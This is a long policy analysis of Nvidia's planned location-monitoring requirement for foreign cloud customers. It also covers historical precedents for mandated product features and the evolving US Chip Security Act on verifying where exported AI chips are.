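These shares mostly reflect voluntary use and should rise as neoclouds comply. It is hard to predict how far, because, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out, Nvidia has not said how many GPUs the requirement covers. Fleet Intelligence was free and useful for maintenance, yet after six months of general availability customers had enrolled only about 1% of chips. This is some evidence that they would never enroll many more voluntarily, but it isn't strong evidence, because six months is a short time for large companies to adopt new software.

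### What Nvidia has left open

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how audits would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia also has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty for refusing. When the Southeast Asian condition became public, existing Nvidia Cloud Partners did not know whether they would have to enrol to keep their status.

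The arrangement also has few outside checks. Nvidia writes the agent, runs the attestation server, signs the inventory report and organises the site visits, so BIS would audit customers largely on Nvidia's evidence. Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer. On 23 November it said the officer would report to a committee of the board, but on 30 November it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board.

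Outside checks matter because Nvidia's own accounting is in dispute. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said in November that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. But Bloomberg reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government fell about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If Bloomberg is right, the government cannot rely on the vendor's figures alone, however good the software becomes.

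### Nvidia's hold over its customers

Nvidia's strongest leverage is the supply of new chips. Official partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to those chips, so a cloud company that hopes to keep growing has good reason to enrol. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules were "another hurdle", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

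Nvidia can also put conditions in its contracts, such as enrolment, site visits and limits on resale, and stop selling to buyers who break them. After the sale, customers still depend on Nvidia for signed firmware and warranty repairs. Nvidia could offer updates and repairs only for enrolled chips, though it has announced no such plan. This would put some pressure on a cloud company with thousands of GPUs to maintain. It would matter less to a smuggler, since a chip keeps working with its existing firmware and a Chinese buyer probably does not expect warranty service.

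This leverage weakens once the chips change hands. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. If both accounts are correct, Megaspeed got the chips from another seller. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The chips in those servers were capable of attestation, but someone would have had to enroll them first.

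Many buyers, including universities and trading companies, also fall outside the requirement because they are not neoclouds. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigated how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, traced some of them through university purchases and others through transshipment in Southeast Asia. The $13.4 million of hardware it identified in those trade routes consisted of A100s, H100s and Ada Lovelace chips, none of which Fleet Intelligence can attest.

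Nvidia cannot monitor a chip that never connects to its service. Its monitoring agent has an offline mode that saves telemetry to local files, for data centres without an outside connection. When the service was still optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that choice for neoclouds that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, but not for someone who buys a smuggled server in Shenzhen.

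Two other limits apply even to an honest, fully enrolled cloud company. Location data does not show who is using the chips, because the operator can rent a server to a different customer without moving it. A separate US rule of November 2026 on remote access is meant to address this problem. Nvidia also cannot control the AMD accelerators in the same data center, and if it makes its terms much stricter than AMD's, some buyers may move more of their orders to AMD.

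### Nvidia's changing position

In 2025 Nvidia told congressional staff that it could not meet the Chip Security Act's requirement to locate chips. Former staff members recalled the company saying that this would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to fake, according to the Semafor report that Freedom Bunker relays. That August, Nvidia also argued publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Four months later it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence.

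In private, the company seems to have been more confident. Bill Foster, the act's co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical talks with "yes, of course we can do it", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment, so Foster's account is unconfirmed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had opposed the bill and called its requirements potentially unfeasible.

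Nvidia has also played down the need for tracking. In a June 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee contrasted Huang's claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with recent smuggling indictments. By October, Nvidia was saying that the diversion uncovered by authorities and the press was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already had. This weaker claim accepts that some diversion happened. Eight weeks later, the company announced the neocloud requirement to help combat smuggling, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees.

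The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, argues that Nvidia has now conceded that verification is feasible. That is mostly right for a basic version of it. Nvidia can hardly maintain that reporting a chip's location takes entirely new technology while requiring customers to use a tool that it says verifies location. Its other objection, that tracking would be easy to fake, remains, and it applies to the site names in Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has been consistent about kill switches, since the agent can only read data.

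### Other vendors

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses a similar system to track its TPUs across all its data centres and guard against theft and other security breaches, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that location tracking is practical on accelerators other than GPUs. But Alphabet would be both the vendor and the owner of these chips, so its system may not have to withstand an owner who lies about where they are, as an export regime's would.

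Whether AMD or Intel offers a location service comparable to Fleet Intelligence, or requires one of its overseas customers, is unclear.

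## Voluntary adoption, shared standards or a mandate: what earlier cases show

Nvidia's scheme binds only Nvidia's customers. Other vendors could add the same feature voluntarily, an industry body could make it a condition of a licence they all need, or a government could require it by law. Governments and companies have tried all three approaches with televisions, video recorders, copiers, trucks and phones.

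Mandates put the required feature into nearly every new product, usually within five years. Licensing did about as well when makers needed a licence to sell a useful product. Voluntary schemes worked mainly where makers had little reason to refuse. But a feature can be in every product and still not work. The precedents are least encouraging where the owner gains by defeating the feature, as some owners of AI chips would.

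### Television tuners

In 1952 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, put 1,433 of its 2,002 planned television stations on a new ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band. Most sets could receive only the older very-high-frequency (VHF) band. Viewers wouldn't pay extra for a UHF tuner when there was so little to watch on it, and UHF stations went bankrupt because they had too few viewers. Webbink's *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, an economic study written around 1970, reports that fewer than 10% of new sets could receive UHF by 1959–61.

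The All-Channel Receiver Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 87-529*, 1962) let the FCC require television sets to receive every channel. It also barred anyone from importing a non-compliant set for sale or shipping one across state lines. The duty therefore fell on makers and importers, and any that refused to comply lost access to the national market. The act did not cover sets built and sold within one state, as a supporter conceded in the House debate reported by Television Digest (1962), but few large manufacturers could have survived on sales in one state.

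The FCC set a deadline of 30 April 1964, 21 months after the act became law. Manufacturers said a crash programme to comply a year earlier would cost each of them up to $4.5 million, according to Television Digest (1962). From the deadline on, essentially all new sets had a UHF tuner, but households kept their old sets for years. The share of television homes with a UHF set rose from 9.6% in 1964 to 27.6% in 1966 and 54.9% in 1969.

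Witnesses had told Congress that the tuner would add $15 to $30 to the price of a set. Webbink assumed $10 and estimated that buyers paid at least $550 million for the tuners in 55 million sets between 1964 and 1968. On his assumptions, about a tenth of those sets would have had the tuner without the law, which reduces the cost of the law to about $495 million. The number of UHF stations rose by 91 over the same years, so the public spent more than $5 million per additional station, compared with about $300,000 to build a small black-and-white station.

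The law's effect on broadcasting was modest. The number of commercial UHF stations rose from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970, but VHF channels were running out, so some of those stations would probably have opened anyway. Only 45% of UHF stations made a profit in 1968, down from 57% in 1962. Webbink concluded that the law had largely failed to meet its goals, though he was writing when barely half of homes had a UHF set. A mailing-list post, *Bert might enjoy reading about the 1952 FCC spectrum allocation decision*, quotes a 1978 Senate report with the same conclusion. By then nearly all sets had a UHF tuner, but UHF reception was still worse than VHF reception.

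In 1980, a court struck down an FCC order requiring better UHF reception because the act let the agency require only "adequate" reception. *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (Roberts, 2003) recounts that decision while ruling on a second tuner mandate, for digital television.

The FCC originally expected the market to supply digital tuners. Buyers bought only about 200,000 in 2001, enough for 0.2% of television households, though they could choose from 40 models by 2002. Nvidia's free monitoring software was similarly slow to spread. In August 2002 the FCC required digital tuners in all sets of 13 inches or more, starting with half of the largest sets in July 2004 and ending with the smallest in July 2007. It later brought the last deadline forward to March 2007.

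The manufacturers' trade association sued, pointing out that 85% of households had cable or satellite service and did not need the tuner. It said a tuner would add $200 to the price of a set for the foreseeable future, while three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75 by 2007 and the broadcasters' consultants predicted $16. The court called the FCC's handling of these figures "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but upheld the order, because the 1962 act covered "all frequencies" and plainly allowed the agency to make people pay for a feature they did not want.

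The mandate has outlasted the analogue technology it was written for. The current rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires television sets to receive digital channels but no longer analogue ones.

### Video recorders and the V-chip

Film studios protected videotapes from copying with a technique from Macrovision. Most video recorders had an automatic gain control, a circuit that adjusts the recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision added false pulses to a part of the signal that viewers do not see. The pulses did not affect the picture on a television, but they made the recorder set the wrong level and produce a badly distorted copy. Manufacturers could have redesigned the circuit to ignore the pulses, and until 1998 no law stopped them, as Macrovision acknowledged in a press release reproduced in DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection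 to become industry standard* (1998).

Section 1201(k) of the copyright code (U.S. Code, 2011) bars anyone from making, importing or selling an analogue video recorder that does not respond to the copy-control technique. Makers had 18 months to comply, but the law immediately prohibited them from redesigning a conforming model so that it no longer conformed. The law defines conformity by the result, so a recorder must either refuse to record or produce a "meaningfully distorted" copy. Formats with few sales were exempt until they reached 1,000 recorders a year for Beta or 20,000 for one type of 8mm machine. Professional and second-hand recorders were also exempt.

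The law also barred studios from using the technique to stop people from recording ordinary free broadcasts, though they could use it on tapes, pay-per-view and subscription channels. This limit probably helped the law pass. In *Senate Hearing 107-1154*, the committee's chairman, Ernest Hollings, said the government had led on the UHF tuner mandate, whereas industry had agreed on copy control before Congress mandated it.

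Compliance cost most makers little because their recorders already responded to the pulses. The law probably worked for as long as people used videotape. But it defines a recorder as a device that writes analogue signals to magnetic tape, so it did not cover the DVD recorders and computers that viewers switched to.

The V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating, was also inexpensive. Television sets already had a decoder for closed captions, required by an earlier law, and it could read the ratings too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the V-chip in sets of 13 inches or more, and the FCC gave makers until July 1999 to include it in half of their models and until January 2000 for the rest. Every new set of that size had the feature within four years, but using it was up to parents, and a Kaiser Family Foundation survey in 2001 found that only 7% of them had done so.

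### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a small piece of data that a station could add to a digital programme. Receivers would have had to recognise it and stop viewers from sending the programme over the internet. According to Public Knowledge's *Initial Brief* (2004), written for the groups that challenged the rule, a working group led by people from the film and electronics industries developed the proposal. The FCC adopted it in November 2003, with a deadline of July 2005.

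Two months before that deadline, the D.C. Circuit, which had upheld the digital tuner order, struck down the broadcast flag in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005). The judges found that the FCC had "never before asserted such sweeping authority" and had once told Congress that it had no such power. The FCC's power to regulate how a set received a broadcast did not extend to what the set did with the programme afterwards.

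The tuner order and the flag came from the same agency, applied to the same products and would have been enforced in much the same way. The tuner order survived because Congress had passed a statute that covered it. The flag and the video recorder rule both had considerable industry support, but Congress had enacted only the recorder rule.

### Licences and voluntary agreements

No law required DVD players to include copy protection. The studios scrambled their discs, and a maker could get the keys to unscramble them only by signing a licence that required its players to restrict copying. A maker that refused could still sell players, but they could not legally play Hollywood films. Nearly all players therefore had copy protection from the start. HDCP, the copy protection on HDMI cables, works the same way, since a television without a licence cannot show protected video from a licensed player.

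Such licences bring in every maker quickly, but determined users still broke the protection. In 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, programmers extracted a key from one company's poorly protected software player and published a program that unscrambled DVDs. In 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP. In a shared scheme of this kind, one careless licensee or one leaked common secret can expose every maker's products at once.

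Banknote detection is the best example of voluntary adoption. A group of central banks supplies technology that recognises banknotes, and makers of colour copiers, printers and image software build it in, though they have no general legal duty to. They lose almost nothing by doing so, since very few customers need to copy banknotes and no company wants a reputation for helping counterfeiters. There are no good public figures on what share of products carry the technology or how much counterfeiting it has prevented. It probably deters mostly casual counterfeiters, since serious ones can use older equipment or a printing press.

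The Clipper chip was also voluntary, and it failed. The US government proposed it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key, for use in authorised wiretaps. The government tried to create demand by buying Clipper phones and making them easier to export. AT&T built a product around the chip, but few private customers wanted encryption that the government could undo, and foreign customers had even less reason to buy it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge the data that identified the key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A user could try all 65,536 possible values in less than two hours, and then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

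### The digital tachograph

A tachograph records how long a truck or coach driver has been at the wheel. Drivers and haulage companies can make money by falsifying the record, so the tachograph is a better precedent for regulating AI chips than any of the television cases.

A 1998 European regulation replaced paper charts with a digital device that signs its records cryptographically. Vehicle makers had to fit the device in every new truck and coach the rule covered, or the vehicle could not be registered. The requirement did not take effect until May 2006, nearly eight years later, because the technical specification and the national systems for issuing driver cards took longer than planned. After that, essentially every new vehicle covered by the rule had the device.

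Governments supplemented the tachograph with other checks. Approved workshops install and recalibrate it, and inspectors have to check at least 3% of drivers' working days at the roadside and at company premises. Drivers still cheated, some by putting a magnet beside the gearbox sensor so that a moving truck appeared to be parked. From 2012 the EU required new tachographs to check the sensor against a second source of motion data. Since 2019 new tachographs have also recorded the vehicle's satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Operators had to replace older tachographs in trucks on international routes by August 2025.

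The tachograph has probably made cheating more difficult and easier to detect, though nobody can count the fraud that inspectors miss. This required a law making the device compulsory, physical inspections and a series of upgrades, including replacing devices in vehicles already on the road.

### Phone locks

In August 2014 California passed a law requiring smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to have an anti-theft lock. The lock had to let owners disable a stolen phone remotely and had to survive a reset. During set-up, the phone had to prompt its owner to turn the lock on. A seller who knowingly broke the rule faced a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

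Phone makers applied the anti-theft lock far beyond California, because a separate model for one state would have cost more than a common one. Many were also already close to complying. Apple had introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, and the industry had promised in April 2014 to offer similar tools.

In February 2015, officials from San Francisco, New York and London reported that in the year after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, while smartphone thefts in London fell by half. The figures suggest that the lock helped, but they are little evidence of the law's effect because they predate its deadline. They are also before-and-after comparisons, so policing or other trends may account for part of the fall. Phone theft in London later rose again even though nearly every phone had a lock, as thieves found they could sell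 stolen phones for parts or export them.

Activation Lock is also the closest of these cases to a licensing feature, because a phone that has been reset works only if Apple's server approves it. But the phone's owner wants that check, and the thief trying to defeat it usually has one phone and little equipment. The owner of a licensed AI chip could be the one trying to defeat the check.

### What decided the outcomes

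| Feature | What bound hold-outs | Time to reach new products | Share of new products | Did it do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF tuner | ban on interstate shipment and import | 21 months from the act | nearly all | only partly |
| Digital tuner | the same act | under 5 years from the order | nearly all | yes, for reception |
| Video recorder copy control | ban on manufacture, import and sale | 18 months | nearly all consumer models | yes, until tape died out |
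| V-chip | ban on shipment and import | nearly 4 years | nearly all sets of 13 inches or more | few parents used it |
| Digital tachograph | no registration without it | nearly 8 years | nearly all covered vehicles | partly, with inspections |
| DVD and HDMI protection | no keys without a licence | from launch for DVD | nearly all DVD players | against casual copying |
| Banknote detection | nothing; makers agreed | unclear | no public figure | no public measurement |
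| Phone lock | ban on sale in California | 10 months | nearly all smartphones | probably, for a time |
| Broadcast flag | an order without legal authority | never | no binding requirement | no |
| Clipper chip | nothing; government purchases | never | very few | no |

A lack of legal authority explains why the broadcast flag failed but little else in the table, because every other mandate had a statute or regulation behind it. The ability to stop a sale explains more, because in every successful mandate a government could block a non-compliant product at a border, a shop or a registration office without knowing who would eventually use it. DVD licensors had no such power, but they controlled the decryption keys, which player makers needed as much as they needed access to the market.

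How quickly a mandate took effect depended mostly on whether the technique already existed in products. Makers of video recorders and phones needed 18 months or less. The tachograph mandate required a new device, new cards and new institutions, and took about five times as long as the video recorder mandate.

Whether the feature then achieved its purpose depended on whether users had a reason to defeat it. Television owners had no reason to remove a tuner, and most would not have known how. DVD owners had a mild reason to defeat copy protection, and one successful attack made it possible for all of them. Truck drivers had a financial reason to tamper with tachographs, and their governments have been inspecting and upgrading the devices ever since.

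The cases are a small and uneven sample. Successful mandates become routine and attract little study, while the failures people remember tend to be dramatic. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a mandate can fail than of how often mandates succeed.

### How far AI chips match

A mandate for AI chips would have a clear legal basis only for some of them. BIS controls exports, so it can reasonably claim the power to set conditions on exported chips. A BIS rule for TPUs that Google installs in an American data centre would look more like the broadcast flag, where an agency extended an old power to something new. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would provide a firmer basis, but only for exported chips. Courts also defer to agencies less than they did in 2003. The court that upheld the digital tuner order applied a doctrine of deferring to an agency's reasonable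 reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024. The tuner order might well have survived anyway because the 1962 act was worded so broadly, and a chip statute should be at least as explicit.

Sales of merchant chips are easier to police than television sales were, because only a handful of companies design the chips and each one costs tens of thousands of dollars. But a television tuner needed no checks after the sale, while a chip can be moved the next day, so a location rule would need continuing checks like those for tachographs. In-house accelerators are not sold, so regulators would have no sale to block.

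Some features are closer to ready than others. Location verification resembles the video recorder case. Much of the hardware it needs is already in chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the firmware would probably cost less than the $4.5 million (in 1962 dollars) that one television maker said an early UHF deadline might cost. A deadline of 18 months to two years therefore seems realistic for the large vendors. Tamper-resistant metering and licensing are closer to the tachograph. Ansari cites an estimate of up to eight years to develop and adopt them, about as long as Europe took to get the tachograph into new vehicles.

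AI chips differ most from the successful cases in who owns them. Television makers sold to millions of households, none of which could afford to attack a tuner. AI chips have few buyers, and many of them can afford excellent engineers. A few programmers broke the DVD scheme without making any money from it. A smuggler with 2,400 B300s, worth about $100 million at $43,000 each, could spend several million dollars on defeating a location check and still profit, and a state could spend far more.

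Having few buyers also helps the regulator. European inspectors can check only a sample of the days drivers work, but a government could visit every large data centre in its territory several times a year. These visits would be fairly cheap relative to clusters that cost billions of dollars, whereas inspecting every television that often would be expensive.

UHF stations benefited when half of homes had the tuner, and studios benefited from copy control even though some people got around it. A rule against chip smuggling could also tolerate gaps, but a limit on training runs would have to cover nearly all of the world's AI computing capacity. None of these precedents shows a feature achieving anything close to that coverage when owners wanted to defeat it.

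A licence-based scheme would need to offer something that, like Hollywood's films, every vendor wants and cannot get elsewhere. Access to advanced manufacturing is the obvious candidate. Sales to large customers might be another. If the leading cloud companies and AI developers refused to buy accelerators that lacked attestation, AMD and the startups would have a strong commercial reason to add it. But Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and they could exempt those from the condition.

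One government also cannot count on its rule spreading the way California's did. Phone makers sold one model everywhere because two would have cost more. Nvidia has already designed slower chips for China to stay within American export limits, so it is willing to make a separate version for a large enough market. A separate version would cost even less for a feature that exists mostly in firmware, because a vendor could turn on location verification in the countries that require it and leave it off everywhere else.

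## Writing one requirement that different chips can meet

A government that wants to bind every vendor has to describe the required feature in terms that apply equally to a GPU, a hall full of TPUs and a wafer-sized processor. It can specify a result and let each vendor choose how to achieve it, or it can specify the parts and steps that all vendors must use. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required one function, location verification. By June 2026 its sponsors had replaced this with a broader result and a list of acceptable ways to achieve it. The newer text would cover every vendor that exports AI chips, but the Commerce Department could accept an occasional stock count from one vendor while requiring daily location checks from another.

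### Results and methods

A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the company, as when a car must be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. A design-prescriptive rule names the component or method, for example by requiring disc brakes.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, argues that the choice should depend on how much the companies differ and how easily the regulator can measure the result. If the companies are much alike, one prescribed method suits them all, and an inspector only has to check that they use it. If they differ but the result is easy to measure, a performance-based rule lets each company find its cheapest solution. If they differ and the result is hard to measure, the paper favours a management-based rule, under which each company writes, follows and documents its own plan for controlling the risk, as food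 safety rules often require.

Accelerator vendors differ a great deal, which is a reason not to prescribe a design. But the result a rule requires is also hard to measure, because a regulator who could easily see which country a chip was in would not need a governance feature. A performance-based rule would therefore depend on a test, and companies may design chips to pass the test without achieving the result. Coglianese and Jennifer Nash discuss the best-known example of this problem in *The Law of the Test* (2017). American limits on diesel exhaust were performance-based, and regulators checked them mainly in a laboratory. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. On the road, its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

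A performance-based rule can also be too vague. For example, the 1962 television act used the word "adequate", and a court held the FCC to that word.

Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to write product rules "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" wherever appropriate. A prescribed design can favour whichever company already makes it, which for accelerators would probably be Nvidia. The agreement mainly covers products sold in a member's own market, so it would matter more to a country that required the feature in every accelerator sold there than to the United States when it sets conditions on exports.

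### One demand written both ways

Suppose a government wants each chip to show that it has not left its approved country. A performance-based clause might read:

> For every covered chip in use abroad, the vendor must enable an independent verifier to confirm, at least once a week, that the chip is in its approved country. The method may wrongly accept a chip in another country no more than once in 100 checks, even if the owner controls the building, the server and the network.

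A design-prescriptive clause might read:

> Every covered chip must contain a private signing key that its owner cannot read. Each day, three approved landmark servers must send the chip a random number, which the chip must sign and return. The vendor must report any chip that takes longer than 10 milliseconds to reply to all three.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs nearly meet both clauses, lacking only the landmark servers and the timing. The second clause suits GPUs because it describes what they can already do.

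A TPU pod is a group of Google's chips that are joined by short direct links and work as one machine. A full seventh-generation pod has 9,216 TPUs, typically four to a host computer. The design-prescriptive clause would require a key in every TPU and 27,648 timed exchanges a day. If a TPU had no suitable key, Google would have to redesign it. Under the performance-based clause, Google could instead put the key in a security chip on each of the 2,304 hosts and have each host confirm which TPUs are attached to it. The regulator would then have to satisfy itself that a host would detect it if someone replaced a TPU with something else.

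An honest host that hasn't moved could also fail the 10-millisecond limit, because separate security chips can take tens of milliseconds or more to produce a signature. The performance-based clause would let Google time a faster reply, computed from a secret key that the security chip shares with the verifier, and have the security chip sign the record afterwards.

Each Cerebras machine contains one wafer-scale processor, a single piece of silicon made up of 84 repeated blocks. A rule for "every chip" could mean the whole wafer or each block, but a key for each block would be pointless because nobody can separate the blocks. Under the performance-based clause, Cerebras could put one key in the machine's control electronics, as long as removing the wafer disabled the key. A customer with a few dozen machines might prefer to let an inspector count them instead.

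A single prescribed time limit would also not suit every location. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is no more than 1,500 km from the landmark, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That rules out China if the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a limit of around one millisecond, which many honest operators' data centres would fail to meet. Under a performance-based clause, a vendor could use timing in Malaysia and inspections in northern Vietnam.

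The advantage of the design-prescriptive clause is that everyone knows what compliance means. An official can check for the key and read the log, and a vendor with a small engineering team does not have to invent a method and prove that it works. Under the performance-based clause, the regulator has to decide whether a GPU's timed replies, a host's report on its TPUs and an inspector's count all meet the same one-in-100 limit.

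### From location verification to a choice of mechanisms

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The House text, listed in AGORA's archive of AI laws and bills as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. It required this function without specifying a technique, so it was less prescriptive than the second clause above. Export licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

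The bill made little progress until March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. On 28 June Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that by mid-July the managers of the Senate's defence bill also planned to include the Chip Security Act.

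Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the act's prospects improved again in November, when a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led to a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to go into the final defence bill. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg on 4 December, quoting unnamed people who said the act had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the text of the defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.

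The most recent full text is therefore the House amendment of 28 June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), called the "June text" below. The final law may differ from it. "Minimal changes" could also mean changes from the Senate's version.

The table compares the June text with its two predecessors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes key passages of the March version. It is a critical reading by Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience.

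| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | House amendment, 28 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | location verification | reliable verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | the same, so far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Deadline | 180 days | one year | one year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | mandatory | mandatory | at Commerce's discretion |
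| Study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | it must require them | it may require them | it may require them |

Under the June text, Commerce would have to send Congress a report within 210 days of enactment, propose a rule within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. Commerce would have 95 days between its proposal and its final rule to hear from companies and settle the technical details. Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

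Commerce could accept any of these as a chip security mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps secure control of them;
- location verification by timing replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that in Commerce's judgement can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

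The bill calls the second option an attestation, by which it means a company's statement about its stock. The statement need not involve a signed message from any chip. This option resembles a management-based rule because it depends on how well a company controls its own hardware.

The required result also became narrower. Under the 2025 wording, a chip was out of place if it was anywhere other than the location on its licence. Under the June text, it matters only whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. If someone moved a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, the 2025 wording would have required a report, but the move might not count under the June wording. This makes the task easier in one respect, because timing a chip's replies works better for ruling out countries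 than for pinpointing the chip.

The June text also does not settle who has to comply. It requires only that a chip have a mechanism when someone exports it, although FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal to members of Congress before the committee vote, described the duty as falling on chip manufacturers. Commerce would have to consult on which categories of people the rule covers. The amendment exempts companies that only fabricate chips, so the designer and the exporter are the likeliest candidates. Breaking the rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act, under which a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction.

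### The case against the act and its supporters' replies

Most of the published objections date from 2025 and attack the first version of the bill. The June text answers some of them.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSIS made a similar case, proposing that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conduct the review and arguing that 180 days was too short because major design changes take two to three years.

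Supporters answered that timing replies needs only a software update, and that Nvidia had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The trade groups had also asked that, before any mandate, the technology be proven to work at global scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a catch-22, since nobody could prove this without deploying the technology first.

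The supporters are more convincing about Nvidia, especially now that Nvidia requires some customers to use its own monitoring tool. Their argument is weaker for a vendor whose chips have no suitable key. The June text partly accommodates both sides. It gives Commerce a year and starts with a study that Commerce could assign to NIST, one of its own agencies. It does not direct Commerce to mandate any location mechanism that would need physical changes to hardware, and a vendor with unsuitable chips could comply through audits.

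The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that because vendors sell the same chips at home and abroad, a flaw in the mechanism could reveal the location of chips in American military or infrastructure systems, or even let an attacker disable them. Older chips might keep such a flaw for years. The 2025 bill also ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the center read as a step towards a kill switch.

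That last objection was fair at the time. The June text no longer orders that study or a study of methods for checking a chip's workload, though Commerce may still examine any other method it considers appropriate. It also provides that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This means only that the act does not order Commerce to require such a mechanism, and it does not affect any power Commerce has under other export laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the provision when it describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

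The supporters also promise more privacy than the June text guarantees. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and could compel anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. Rehman wants that record to be mandatory, because it would help enforcement and perhaps a future treaty. It would also be an attractive target for hackers. The record seems a greater risk than the timing software, since data-centre GPUs can already send their operators far more revealing information about power use and temperature.

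CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both argued that owners could fake a chip's location, and CSIS mentioned proxies and artificial delays. This objection holds for estimates based on typical internet delays but not for the distance limit, which extra delay cannot defeat. Both groups also warned that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Supporters have no answer to this within the act. Congress is addressing remote access separately in the AI Overwatch Act, another bill headed for the same defence package.

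Some data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is poor evidence that it was smuggled. Supporters reply that disconnected sites can use audits. If Commerce required companies to report chips that failed a check, it would first have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

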